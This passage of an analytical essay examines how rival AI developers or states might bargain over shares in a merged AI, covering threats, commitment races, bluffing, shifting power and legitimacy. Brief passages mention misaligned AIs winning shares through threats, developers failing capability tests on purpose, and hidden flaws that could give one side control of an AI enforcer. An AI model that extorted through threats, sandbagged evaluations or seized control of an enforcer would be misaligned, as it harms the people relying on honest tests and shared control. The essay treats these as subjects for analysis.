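| Split-the-surplus, in utility | 50% | 71.5% |

Anbarci and colleagues left the Nash solution out of their proofs because its algebra is too different, but in their simulations it behaved most like Kalai-Smorodinsky, as it does here. A later extension, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, finds that Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, while at least one of the other rules can support peace with no arms if the two sides have enough to gain from trade.

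This partly applies to compute. Rivals in an AI race have no enforceable limit on how much they build before they sign, they can't easily get the money back, and chips improve their prospects if talks fail. But unlike the guns in the model, chips also earn money and do research, which makes the build-up larger. If a chip keeps half its value for its owner after the deal, its real cost is halved, so each party in the contest above would buy 50 units' worth and still lose 25. The extra chips also speed up the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring forward the expected arrival of AGI, but can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depending on the size of the market.

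The model also assumes that each extra gun adds less than the one before. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) argue that this fits a naval race, where the hundredth ship matters less than the first. But they argue that AI research may bring increasing returns near a breakthrough. If so, there may be no level of spending at which both sides are content to stop.

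The ranking of the rules holds only for parties that are fairly similar or have a great deal at stake. When the parties are very different, there may be no rule that is best for both. The ranking therefore applies better to two leading laboratories than to the United States and China, whose contributions are far less equal.

### Choosing threats before bargaining

Chips at least have other uses. Some ways of raising a share consist only of being able to hurt the other party.

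In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his bargaining theory to cases where the parties choose their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007) explain the game's two stages in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*. First, each party independently chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and the two choices determine the disagreement point. The Nash solution then divides what is available.

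If utility is linear and the parties can pay each other, the first party gets

(V + d1 − d2)/2

where d1 and d2 are what the two would get without a deal. Lowering the rival's d2 by one unit is worth as much as raising one's own d1 by one unit. Any threat that would hurt the rival more than the party making it therefore brings in a larger share.

Suppose V is 100 and each party would get 40 without a deal, so they split the prize evenly. The first party then develops a way to sabotage its rival's data centres. Using it would reduce the rival's payoff by 30 and the first party's by 5. The disagreement point moves to 35 and 10, and the first party's share rises to 62.5, although it never carries out the sabotage.

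If developing this ability uses up 10 units, the first party still gains, ending with 52.5 units instead of 50. The second party then benefits from developing it too, because it would keep 40 units instead of 37.5. Once both have the ability, they split the prize evenly again, but each is 10 units worse off than at the start.

Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* makes the same point about extortion. If a rival would pay $1,000 to avoid some harm, the ability to inflict that harm at no cost to oneself is worth $500. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the two misaligned AIs get their large share of space through such threats.

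Nash's solution requires the threat to be binding. Otherwise, the first party would have no reason to carry out the sabotage once talks had failed, since it would lose 5 units by doing so. Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find enforcement much less of a problem when the parties interact repeatedly and can sign contracts. In their 2007 model, the parties affect each other's payoffs while they negotiate, and there is a tiny chance that either is too stubborn to compromise. A party can then get almost the whole share that Nash's theory gives it by demanding that share, refusing anything less, and carrying out its threat until the other gives in. Because the harm happens during the talks, the threat doesn't rely on a promise about what will happen afterward. A government that cut off a rival's chip supply while negotiating would be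 using this strategy, provided the cut-off hurt the rival more than it hurt the government.

### Separating bargaining from extortion

Diffractor blames an assumption that having more options can never reduce what a party gets. The game of chicken is a counterexample. If a driver's car can't swerve, through no fault of the driver, a sensible opponent will get out of the way. If the car can swerve, the opponent can insist that the driver do so some of the time. It doesn't make sense to yield to a driver who chose the threat because it would work.

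The proposed remedy is to calculate the disagreement point from what each party would actually want to do if talks failed, given what the other would do. In the example, the first party would lose 5 units through sabotage and gain nothing, so the calculation excludes it. The disagreement point returns to 40 and 40, and the split returns to 50/50.

Diffractor acknowledges two gaps. There may be many pairs of fallback plans in which each plan is the best response to the other, with no obvious way to choose between the pairs. With more than two parties, what a coalition could get depends on whether the outsiders fight each other or cooperate. One commenter adds that a party could change its preferences before bargaining so that it really wants to do harm. A developer could do this by training its AI to value a rival's losses.

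The remedy also doesn't prevent the ordinary build-up of chips. It excludes only actions that a side wouldn't want to take if talks failed, such as sabotage, and each side would want to race with every chip it has.

Other rules directly try to keep destructive power from improving a party's bargaining position. Such a rule can ensure that a party gains nothing from a button that would destroy a fixed amount of the other's utility regardless of what the other does. Conditional threats are harder to exclude because "I will attack unless you pay" has almost the same structure as "I will help if you pay", and a rule that ignored both would prevent ordinary trade.

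Another approach accepts that threats will affect the shares and tries to reduce the damage if someone carries them out. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, studies changes in how AIs bargain that leave everyone better off whatever strategies they started with. An AI might give its successor a surrogate goal, something harmless that the successor cares about slightly more than its original goal, so that rivals threaten the surrogate instead. In another example, two AIs negotiate over a successor's values, and one would set off a doomsday device if their demands clashed. They could agree beforehand that if their demands clash, both will attempt a takeover without the device being used.

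These changes deliberately leave bargaining power as it was. Each party makes the same demands as before, so the victim of extortion still gives in. A party might even demand more, because failure would now harm it less. Its rival would then have reason to refuse the arrangement.

Social norms may also give everyone less reason to arm. Anbarci and colleagues suggest that diplomats from well-armed countries may not just be posturing when they condemn the use of threats. Their condemnation may help maintain a norm that threats should count for little in a settlement.

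### Racing to commit

A party can also raise its share without new weapons or chips by committing to a demand before its rival does. *The Commitment Races problem* explains why agents that care only about consequences would hurry to do this. They give in to credible threats and expect others to do the same, so each wants to commit first.

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, models two AIs that can bind themselves to a procedure before bargaining, such as never accepting less than half. They can also develop better ways to commit, and open or close the channels through which they learn about each other's commitments. The bargaining phase begins once each knows the other's procedure. If their demands are compatible, they divide the resource. If one insists on 50% and the other on 70%, each carries out its plan for failed bargaining,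 which may mean fighting.

In the Forethought race at even odds, a party that visibly commits to 60% before its rival has committed to anything should get it, because the rival prefers 40% to a race worth 1%. If both commit to 60% before seeing the other's choice, they race. With logarithmic utility, and if two uncommitted parties would split evenly, committing to 60% is worthwhile only when the chance that the rival has done the same is below about 5%. With linear utility and a 20% risk of ruin, committing to 55% from the same even split is worthwhile whenever that chance is below 50%. DiGiovanni does not assume that AIs estimate these chances accurately, so two AIs could each take a gamble that looked safe and end up in a race neither wanted.

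An AI could promise to withdraw its demand if it turned out to clash with a rival's. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda points out that a rival that knew this could demand more and wait for the withdrawal, so an AI might prefer to make its commitment unconditional. It might also cut off incoming information, to show that a rival's early commitment can't influence it. If both do this, neither will know in advance that their demands clash. A mandatory delay before any commitment becomes binding would catch some clashes, though the parties might then compete over who had to back down when the delay ended.

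### Bluffing and concealment

DiGiovanni's model leaves out private information. In practice, a party can claim power it doesn't have, which is easier than building it. If two parties each have 100 units of compute and one reports 125, its share under a proportional rule rises from 50% to 55.6%. If both report 125, each share returns to 50%, but neither party can trust the other's figures.

Hiding strength earns a party no credit under a rule that sets weights by power, but it preserves an advantage in case the talks fail. Capability tests catch bluffs better than they catch concealment, since a developer can fail a test on purpose but can't pass one that is beyond its models. Concealment does have a drawback. Stafford and Trager note that a leader can probably keep research gains secret only by not turning them into products.

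*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. A shared disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may either both race or both hold back in equilibrium. Holding back is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. For example, suppose safety advances at half the firms' top speed and each firm can hide its progress for six months. If one firm secretly raced while its rival kept pace with safety, it would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival found out.

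A party with a secret advantage could ask for a larger share on condition that an inspection confirms the advantage. Its rival could safely agree in advance, since it would give up nothing extra if the inspection found no advantage. But asking for the inspection reveals that there is something to find, and the rival may start looking for it before signing.

### Past dates, audits and harmless inputs

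The most direct way to prevent a build-up is to measure power as of a past date. If shares depend on the compute each party had at the end of last year, buying chips today doesn't change them, so the incentive to build up in the contest model disappears. Intelsat's founders did something similar by basing votes on existing telephone traffic. Nobody had made those calls to gain votes, although the founders could still argue over which calls to count.

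The date has to come as a surprise, because parties that expect one to be chosen eventually will build up in advance. For example, when V is 100 and each party thinks there is a 40% chance that the date will fall after today's purchases, each spends 10 units.

The United States and China would also disagree about which date to use. The US share of new compute has grown since 2024, so the United States would want a recent date for compute and China an older one. Their preferences might be reversed for the performance of public models, because leading Chinese models had narrowed the gap by 2026.

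Even when shares are set by a past date, a party can still compare its share with its present strength. Suppose the two sides were equal on the reference date, so the deal would split the prize evenly. In the Forethought race, the stronger side accepts this split as long as its chance of winning is no higher than 92%, the same limit as before. With linear utility and a 20% risk of ruin, the limit falls to 62.5%. A past date therefore works best when the parties are risk-averse and sign soon after choosing it.

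Audits can deter false reports if the penalty is large enough. If inspectors catch one false report in five, the party that would gain 5.6 units by reporting 125 needs to face a penalty of more than 22 units, on top of losing the false gain. Inspection may also help firms hold back, which Fudenberg and Koh find is easier when firms can see each other's progress. But parties still get full credit for genuine chips under an accurate count, so audits alone don't reduce the incentive to spend V/4.

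The parties could also count only inputs that harm nobody, such as money and compute pledged to the joint project, and not weapons or the ability to sabotage. A party could then no longer raise its share under the formula by creating new threats. But a party that already had weapons could still refuse to sign unless it got more than the formula gave it. Inputs would also be difficult to classify, because the same data centre can train a medical model or search for weaknesses in a rival's network.

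The parties would then compete on whatever still counted toward their share. If compute counted, they would keep buying chips and bring AGI closer. If safety research counted instead, the same 50 units of competitive spending would fund something both parties need. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which takes the pace of safety research as given, faster progress on safety makes it easier for firms to hold back together, though it never rules out a race. The parties would also have to judge the quality of the research, since counting papers or researchers' hours would reward large amounts of poor work.

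## Whether the shares hold after signing

The parties' odds of winning the race can keep changing after they sign. A party that pulls ahead may soon think its share is too small, even if the split matched the parties' power when they signed. No court or police force can make the United States or China keep the agreement.

### The commitment problem

Fearon used this problem to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Matthew Adam Kocher explains, in a passage collected in Quotables' *preventive war comitment problem* (2018), that both states would prefer a promise of restraint to a war, but both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state dominates. So the declining state may fight before its rival becomes too strong.

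Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining can break down this way when power shifts far and fast enough, even if neither side has secrets. Suppose two states with linear utility have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. If they fight this year, the winner takes both years' units, but the war destroys a fifth of them. The declining state has an 80% chance of winning now, so fighting is worth 0.8 × 160 = 128 units to it.

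To prevent this, the rising state can give the declining state all 100 units this year. Next year it will concede only what the declining state could then get by fighting. If the declining state's chance of winning has dropped to 50% by then, it gets 40 units next year, and its total of 140 is better than war. If its chance has dropped to 20%, it gets only 16, and its total of 116 is worse than war. In that case, no division of this year's units can prevent war.

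Fearon described a related problem, in which a concession makes the side that receives it more powerful. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded territory from Finland that included a few small islands, and the Finns refused partly because giving way would have left them weaker against the next demand. Chips create a similar problem, because a party that receives its share of a joint project as chips it can remove has better odds in any later race.

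### How far the odds can move

In the logarithmic race model, it is possible to calculate how large a shift a deal can survive. Let s be party A's share of the 10,000 units, and p its chance of winning if the deal collapsed and the race resumed. A stays while its share is worth at least as much to it as racing, and B does the same, so the deal holds while p is between

1 − log10(10,000(1 − s))/4 and log10(10,000s)/4

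Below this range B would rather race, and above it A would.

| A's share | B leaves if p is below | A leaves if p is above | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 70% | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

The even split tolerates the widest swing, because the width is 1 + log10(s(1 − s))/4 and s(1 − s) is largest when s is one half.

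But a wide range helps little if the parties start near one end of it. If A already has a 90% chance of winning, an even split fails once A's odds rise by 2.5 percentage points. Under a 90/10 split, A would stay unless its odds rose by almost 9 points, and B would stay unless A's odds fell by 65 points. In the earlier example, news would change American odds of 80% to either 95% or 65%. An 80/20 split would hold in both cases, but an even split would hold only if the odds fell to 65%.

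The logistic formula for the odds converts these limits into months. If technological uncertainty, σ, is 6 months, an even split holds until one side would lead a resumed race by about 15 months. If σ is 2 months, it holds only until that lead reaches 5 months.

With linear utility, the even split loses its advantage. At a 20% risk of ruin, an even split holds while each party's odds of winning are between 37.5% and 62.5%. A 70/30 split holds while the odds of the party with the larger share are between 62.5% and 87.5%. Both ranges are 25 points wide, so changing the split only moves the range. The parties therefore need shares close to their odds, and even those shares will fail after a moderate shift in power.

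If the odds kept moving until one side was certain to win, no fixed split would survive unless there were some risk of ruin. The parties can prevent this by ensuring that neither can pull far ahead, or by giving up the means to race separately.

### The temptation to cheat

A party that plans to break a deal would probably do so in secret, to get a head start. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model this choice. Their proposed guarantees are security processors attached to AI chips, which could prove what a chip has been used for or block forbidden uses. In the model, keeping to the deal has a utility of 1 for each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe has a utility of 0. Neither side gains by cheating if

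U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

U(W) is the utility of winning, P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the chance that whoever cheats first goes on to win. If U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 10%, the deal is stable if P(W | D) is below 74%.

The result depends heavily on how much a state values dominance. In the logarithmic race, winning everything is worth 1.08 times as much as an even split, so with a 10% risk of catastrophe neither side would cheat even if it were certain to win. With linear utility, winning is worth twice as much as an even split, and at the same risk a state would cheat if its chance of winning were above 56%. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that want ever more and states that mostly want to keep what they have. At that value, a risk of catastrophe above one third would deter cheating however likely a state was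 to win. The general threshold is 1 − 1/U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning relative to an even split. The paper prints it as 1/U(W), which doesn't follow from its condition.

Both sides can have a P(W | D) above one half at once, because each calculates it assuming it cheats first. Suppose two equal rivals could each race for six months before the other noticed. By the logistic formula, the cheater would have a 73% chance of winning if σ is 6 months, just within the 74% limit, but a 95% chance if σ is 2 months. With the shorter σ, inspectors would have to catch cheating within about two months to keep the chance within the limit. The speed of inspection can therefore matter as much as the split.

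The risks also depend on the enforcement method. If the chips only report violations, each side keeps a large stock of unrestricted computing power, so a collapse of the agreement could start a very fast race. If the chips block violations, a state that finds a way around the block gets a bigger advantage, because its rival's chips are still restricted.

An unequal start makes it harder to get the leader to join. Aarne and Petrie think a leader with an 80% chance of winning might still sign, but at their example values it would not, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it and the deal only 1. The weaker side could fix this by offering the leader terms 8% better, a small concession compared with an 80/20 split.

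### Fixed, renegotiated and floating weights

The parties can fix the weights permanently, set a date to renegotiate them, or let them float with each change in power. To compare these rules, suppose the odds in the logarithmic race start even and later move to 95/5, with either side equally likely to end up ahead. The last column gives the guaranteed amount that each side, before it knows who will lead, would value as much as the rule.

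| Rule | Units for the side ahead | Units for the side behind | Value to each side at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed even split, nobody can leave | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Fixed even split, the leader can leave | Race | Race | 100 |
| Renegotiation by the Nash solution | 9,378 | 622 | 2,415 |
| Floating shares equal to the odds | 9,500 | 500 | 2,179 |
| Smallest change that keeps the leader in | 6,310 | 3,690 | 4,825 |

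Floating shares never give either side a reason to leave in this model, because a risk-averse party would always rather have a share equal to its odds of winning than race. But they provide little insurance, since if the odds moved to 100/0, the winner would get everything, just as in a race. Floating also rewards every extra point of power, so the costly build-up before signing would continue indefinitely. If the merged AI's weights floated and both parties had linear utility, a party whose weight rose from 49% to 51% would go from getting nothing to getting everything.

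When renegotiation is scheduled, parties concentrate their build-up of bargaining power in the period before each renewal. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* warns that parties who know a deal will soon expire may race for the strongest bargaining position, which could break up the deal before it ends. Intelsat's members successfully renegotiated their votes, but none of them could have taken control of the others between renegotiations.

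The last rule in the table keeps the shares fixed until one side would leave, then raises that side's share just enough that it stays. *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* (Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall, 1988) shows that the best contract between a worker and an employer who can both walk away follows the same pattern. In the race, this rule preserves nearly all the insurance of a permanent even split, and a party gains nothing from extra power until its odds pass 92%. But a party near that limit would have a strong incentive to exaggerate its odds, and both sides must agree on the odds when they are most likely to dispute them.

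### Weights that fell behind power

Two international institutions show what can happen when weights don't keep up with power. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, bases members' votes mainly on their quotas, the amounts they contribute. The most important decisions need 85% of the votes, and the United States has about 16.5%, so it can block them on its own.

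In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to move more than 6% of quota shares towards emerging economies, which raised China's share from 4% to 6.4%. The US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015, and it took effect in January 2016. By then China's share of world output at market exchange rates had risen from about 9% to about 15%, so even with the new quota, the gap between its quota share and its share of output was wider than in 2010. In December 2023 the governors approved a 50% increase in every quota, which left the shares unchanged. They also asked for proposals by June 2025 to realign the shares, but that date passed without an agreement.

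The United Nations Security Council has changed even less. The UN Charter of 1945 gave a veto to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Amending the charter requires the approval of two thirds of UN members, including all five of those countries. A 1965 amendment enlarged the council from 11 to 15 seats but created no new vetoes. The government in Beijing took over China's seat in 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet one in 1991, but India, Japan and Germany still have no veto. In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, members promised to reform the council without agreeing on who should join it.

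Both institutions have survived for about eighty years, which suggests that weights can fall far behind power without causing members to leave. But members can also act outside them. China led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in January 2016 and gave China about a quarter of the votes and a veto over major decisions. States that can't get a resolution through the Security Council often act without one. A party that had handed everything to a merged AI could not act outside it, so it would have to either accept an outdated weight or try to break the system.

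The amendment rules also caused delays, because countries that stood to lose influence, or their legislatures, could block the change. If a merged AI's weights can change only by unanimous consent, they will probably be just as hard to update.

### Bargaining clout in Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a deal whose rules would change with the balance of power. In its recommended course, Plan A, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of the scenario, the two countries put almost all their AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. They then raise the ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate for both. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, explain that the aim is to replace the race with about a decade of slower,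 more open development.

Countries will sometimes disagree about what to ban. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban the work but Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree to stop it in both countries. In general, a practice is banned everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

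The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a rule like this leaves the deal incomplete. Agreements normally narrow the scope for bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures are meant to do, whereas Plan A gives each side better information and then lets them apply pressure. The essay adds that governments might refuse to sign without knowing how they would settle disputes, and that bargaining power doesn't ensure wise decisions. One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include. The author argued that countries would be better off than today even if they had to muddle through case by case, and said the team would gladly adopt a specific procedure that worked better.

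The reply is fair as a comparison with having no deal, but it doesn't answer the objection that the missing procedure could prevent a deal. It also leaves open what gives a country clout, and Plan A's enforcement mechanism would change that. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes China building its new data centres in Canada and the United States building its own in Mongolia. If the deal ends, each side moves to seize the centres near it, and the owner destroys them first. The plan's term for this is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

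Destruction then becomes the threat point, and the side that would lose less from it gains bargaining power. Suppose the two countries have 100 units to divide, and a breakdown would leave the United States with 10 and China with 30, because the American economy depends more on AI. If utility is linear and the countries can pay each other, the Nash solution would give China 60 units, even though the United States had more chips. The critical essay similarly argues in the ensuing discussion that if China would suffer less from losing the chips, it might even want to trigger the destruction, and that American leaders could foresee this and reject the plan.

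Warnings would also be less reliable than in nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but a government would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to judge whether a rival's research had become dangerous.

Plan A would also try to prevent shifts in power by limiting growth. In an Astral Codex Ten example, the US economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If they started equal, the American economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. If the odds of winning were proportional to the size of the economies, an even split in the logarithmic race would fail in the twelfth year. Equal growth rates would keep the odds at 50/50.

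But equal growth rates preserve the starting ratio, so the countries would still have to agree on that ratio. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, finds no obvious basis for dividing the plan's limits on robots. The United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already had, while a per-person limit would reduce China's lead.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticizes this approach more broadly, arguing that inspections can detect a violation but can't give a state a reason to stay in the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change. Washington would find it hard to accept terms that let China catch up, and Beijing would see terms that preserved an American lead as containment. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, reversible concessions and withdrawal periods. By Friedman's account, the plan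 itself puts the chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%, equivalent to a risk of around 6% a year.

### Weights that follow predictions

Weights can also change because the parties chose to bet on their beliefs. Critch and Russell's theorem gives the exact rule for parties that disagree about what will happen. An efficient merged AI judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and it multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the AI has since observed.

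In the cake example, Alice and Bob also disagree about the colour of the cake that the robot will divide. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. They start with equal weights. If the cake is red, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so she has 90% of the total, which is more than the two thirds she needs to get the whole cake. If the cake is green, Bob gets all of it.

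A whole cake is worth 30 to each of them, so beforehand each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. No robot with fixed weights can give both an expected 27. Critch (2017) concludes in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that parties who refuse to let the weights shift miss a chance to make both better off by their own estimates.

The benefit depends entirely on Alice and Bob disagreeing. The bet produces 30 units of utility in total whatever colour the cake is, while an even split produces 40. They can't both be right to be 90% sure, and a neutral observer who thought the colours equally likely would expect each of them to get only 15.

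Once they see a red cake, Bob is due nothing and would do better under any deal that gave him a slice. He accepted the bet because he expected to win, and he no longer has that reason. Critch and Russell note that their method depends on parties remaining willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets are settled. The theorem assumes that the robot will carry out the policy, so it does not cover cases where the loser can unplug the robot.

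In an AI race, a few wrong predictions could make a party leave the deal even if its power hadn't changed. Suppose two evenly matched parties start with equal weights in the logarithmic race. They disagree about four independent technical questions, and the first party assigns 80% probability to each correct answer while the second assigns 20%. Each answer multiplies the odds between their weights by four in the first party's favor, so the odds reach 256 to 1 after the fourth. The second party's share is then 0.4%, below the 1% it needs to prefer the deal to an even race.

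A minimum weight would prevent this. With a minimum of, say, 10%, the parties could still bet, though for smaller stakes. The minimum might have to rise later if the losing party became more powerful. Critch acknowledges that the theorem leaves out what each party could get without a deal and says that a complete negotiation method must account for it.

### Letting a merged AI enforce the deal

The parties could try to solve the commitment problem by creating an enforcer. *Freeing Thucydides* proposes giving AI systems enough military power to punish anyone who breaks an agreement. People within a country can trust contracts because the state enforces them, and the American states created a similar authority over themselves when they formed a federal government. An AI might follow fixed rules more reliably than any human institution, and rivals could inspect it or train it together. The American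 precedent is mixed, since eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861 and the federal government had to win a war to keep them.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a less drastic option, in which each side installs an AI that would damage that side if it broke the deal. Each side would still need to verify that the other's AI would do what it was built to do, which could be as hard as checking for violations directly. A single jointly built enforcer would be easier to inspect, but the incentive to capture it would be enormous. The paper suggests that joint design might make such an AI tamper-proof, though nobody has yet built an AI that would justify that much trust.

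If the merged AI works and holds all the power, neither party can later break the deal, however its ambitions change. Until then, either could back out during the handover. Suppose two equally strong rivals have agreed on an even split and transfer their assets in stages, and their chances in a race are proportional to the assets they have left. The more A transfers before B does, the more tempted B is to keep its own assets and race. In the logarithmic model, A could transfer about 92% of its assets before B would choose to race. With linear utility and a 20% risk of ruin, A could transfer only 40%. With linear utility and no such risk, B would race if A transferred anything first, so the two would have to transfer at exactly the same time.

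Taking turns transferring small amounts of assets would reduce the danger, especially once the merged AI could defend the deal. If strength simply adds up, the merged AI is as strong as either party once each has transferred a third of its assets, and stronger than both combined once each has transferred more than half. The riskiest period is therefore the first part of the handover, when the merged AI has also been tested least as an enforcer. *Plan A by AI 2040* similarly observes that AI enforcement of Plan A would be weakest when the deal has to start.

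A party could also hide chips or a flaw in the merged AI's design. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. That would allow time for a handover, which Plan A schedules for around 2040. Even then, AIs would control only matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, and humans would still make everyday policy. A hidden flaw would be more dangerous than hidden chips, because it could give the side that hid it control of the enforcer itself.

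*Freeing Thucydides* accepts that rapid AI progress makes commitments harder to keep, but argues that it also increases the pressure to negotiate. A commenter replies that fear of losing could instead lead to war before any agreement is reached. Powell's condition supports the commenter if the balance of power would shift sharply before an enforcer was ready.

A successful handover would make the shares stable whether or not anyone thought them fair. It would also preserve the balance of power at the time of the deal, including any advantage gained by threats or by racing. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that if the AIs were loyal to political leaders instead of to their countries, those leaders could divide everything among themselves and make the arrangement permanent.

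## Whether power gives a right to a share

If a merged AI enforced its own terms, a party that agreed to a tenth of the weight might be stuck with that share forever, so it would matter a great deal whether the other party had any right to the remaining nine tenths. Bargaining theory can estimate what a strong party will get, but an arrangement is legitimate only if people have some reason to accept it beyond fear of the alternative.

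### Force and right

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau tested the idea that might makes right by supposing it was true. Right would then belong to whoever was strongest at the moment, and people could rightly disobey as soon as they could get away with it. He concluded that the word "right" adds nothing to the fact of strength. In his example, a robber's pistol gives him power over a traveller. Handing over the purse is prudent, but a traveller who manages to keep it has broken no duty.

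The argument is a particular problem for permanent weights. Suppose the United States gets 90% of the weight because it has a 90% chance of winning the race against China, but five years later the two countries would have equal chances if the race resumed. If power gave the United States a right to 90%, it now has a right to only 50%. It would have to justify keeping 90% by something other than power, presumably the agreement China signed. Power would still explain why the parties chose the original weights.

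Rousseau thought that all legitimate authority comes from agreements, but that not every agreement creates it. A conqueror may spare a defeated people in return for their obedience, which leaves both sides better off than a massacre would. Rousseau argued that the conqueror never had a right to kill them, so sparing them gives them nothing in exchange, and the bargain only continues the war. A state that offers to leave its rival a tenth of all resources instead of taking everything is making a similar offer, unless it has a right to take everything.

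### Braithwaite's musicians

In a lecture published in 1955, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite used game theory to look for a fair division between two neighbours. Most people thought the lecture had more to do with game theory than with moral philosophy, according to the British Academy's memoir of the political philosopher Brian Barry. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet. They can hear each other through the wall, and both are free to play only at the same hour each evening. Braithwaite used these utilities:

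| What happens in an evening | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both play | 1 | 2 |
| Only Luke plays | 7 | 3 |
| Only Matthew plays | 4 | 10 |
| Neither plays | 2 | 1 |

Luke and Matthew do best by taking turns. Matthew has the better threat because he prefers both playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence. If talks fail, both play every evening. Braithwaite's method puts their utilities on a common scale, on which one unit of Luke's counts as 1.25 of Matthew's, and gives both men the same gain over that outcome. Out of every 43 evenings, Matthew gets 26 and Luke gets 17.

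If silence were the disagreement point instead, the same method would give Luke 26 evenings and Matthew 17, even though neither man's love of music would have changed. The Nash solution, which doesn't compare the two men's utilities, favors Matthew even more, giving him 13 evenings out of every 14 when the noise is the disagreement point.

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) objected that Matthew's extra evenings come purely from his threat advantage. If Matthew were a jazz drummer who didn't care whether Luke played his violin sonatas, he would lose nothing if the talks failed, so on Braithwaite's analysis he could fairly play as often as he liked. "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness," Rawls wrote. He objected only to using game theory to define what is fair, not to its mathematics or its account of how egoists behave. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each,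 and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) cites a later passage in which Rawls also ruled out political power, wealth and natural talent as bases for political justice.

In the Forethought race at odds of 90/10, the United States is in Matthew's position. It gets 88.5% of the resources under the Nash solution because it would lose less than China if talks failed. A state certain to win would be like the drummer and could take everything.

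### What the weaker side gains

The best defence of dividing shares according to bargaining power is that the weaker side would be worse off without a deal. At odds of 95/5 in favour of the United States, the race is worth about as much to China as a guaranteed 1.6 units out of 10,000, while the Nash solution would give it 622. If China's negotiators insisted on half, the United States would race instead. The fairer deal would then protect nobody, including people in other countries who would suffer if the race ended in catastrophe.

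This defence justifies only as much inequality as it takes to keep the strong party from leaving. At 90/10, the United States would still accept an even split, so the need for its signature can't justify giving it 88.5%. At 95/5, it would settle for about 63%, well below the 94% it would get from the Nash solution. If China wasn't sure what the minimum was, it might sensibly offer more, but it would be doing so to reduce the risk of a race, not because it owed the United States a larger share.

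Thomas Hobbes offered a different defence by arguing that agreements made from fear can bind. In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he says that where there is no government, a prisoner who promises an enemy a ransom owes the money because he received his life in return, and that a weaker prince who makes a disadvantageous peace out of fear must keep it. Later in the book, Hobbes argues that if fear cancelled promises, nobody would have a duty to obey any government, since people submit to governments out of fear.

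Hobbes's exceptions make this a weak basis for a merger. The weaker prince may return to war if a new and just cause of fear arises. If neither side has yet done its part, any reasonable suspicion voids the agreement unless a common power can enforce it. And nobody can give up the right to resist an attack on their life. By this reasoning, China could owe the United States 90% of the resources and still have the right to fight back if the merged AI attacked its people, whatever the contract said.

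### Consent when the alternative is a threat

Rousseau's robber and Hobbes's captor make nearly the same offer, but the two philosophers reach opposite verdicts. One way to decide between them is to ask who created the danger. A tug owner who charges the captain of a sinking ship a high price drives a hard bargain but didn't cause the storm, whereas the robber created the danger that the traveller pays to escape.

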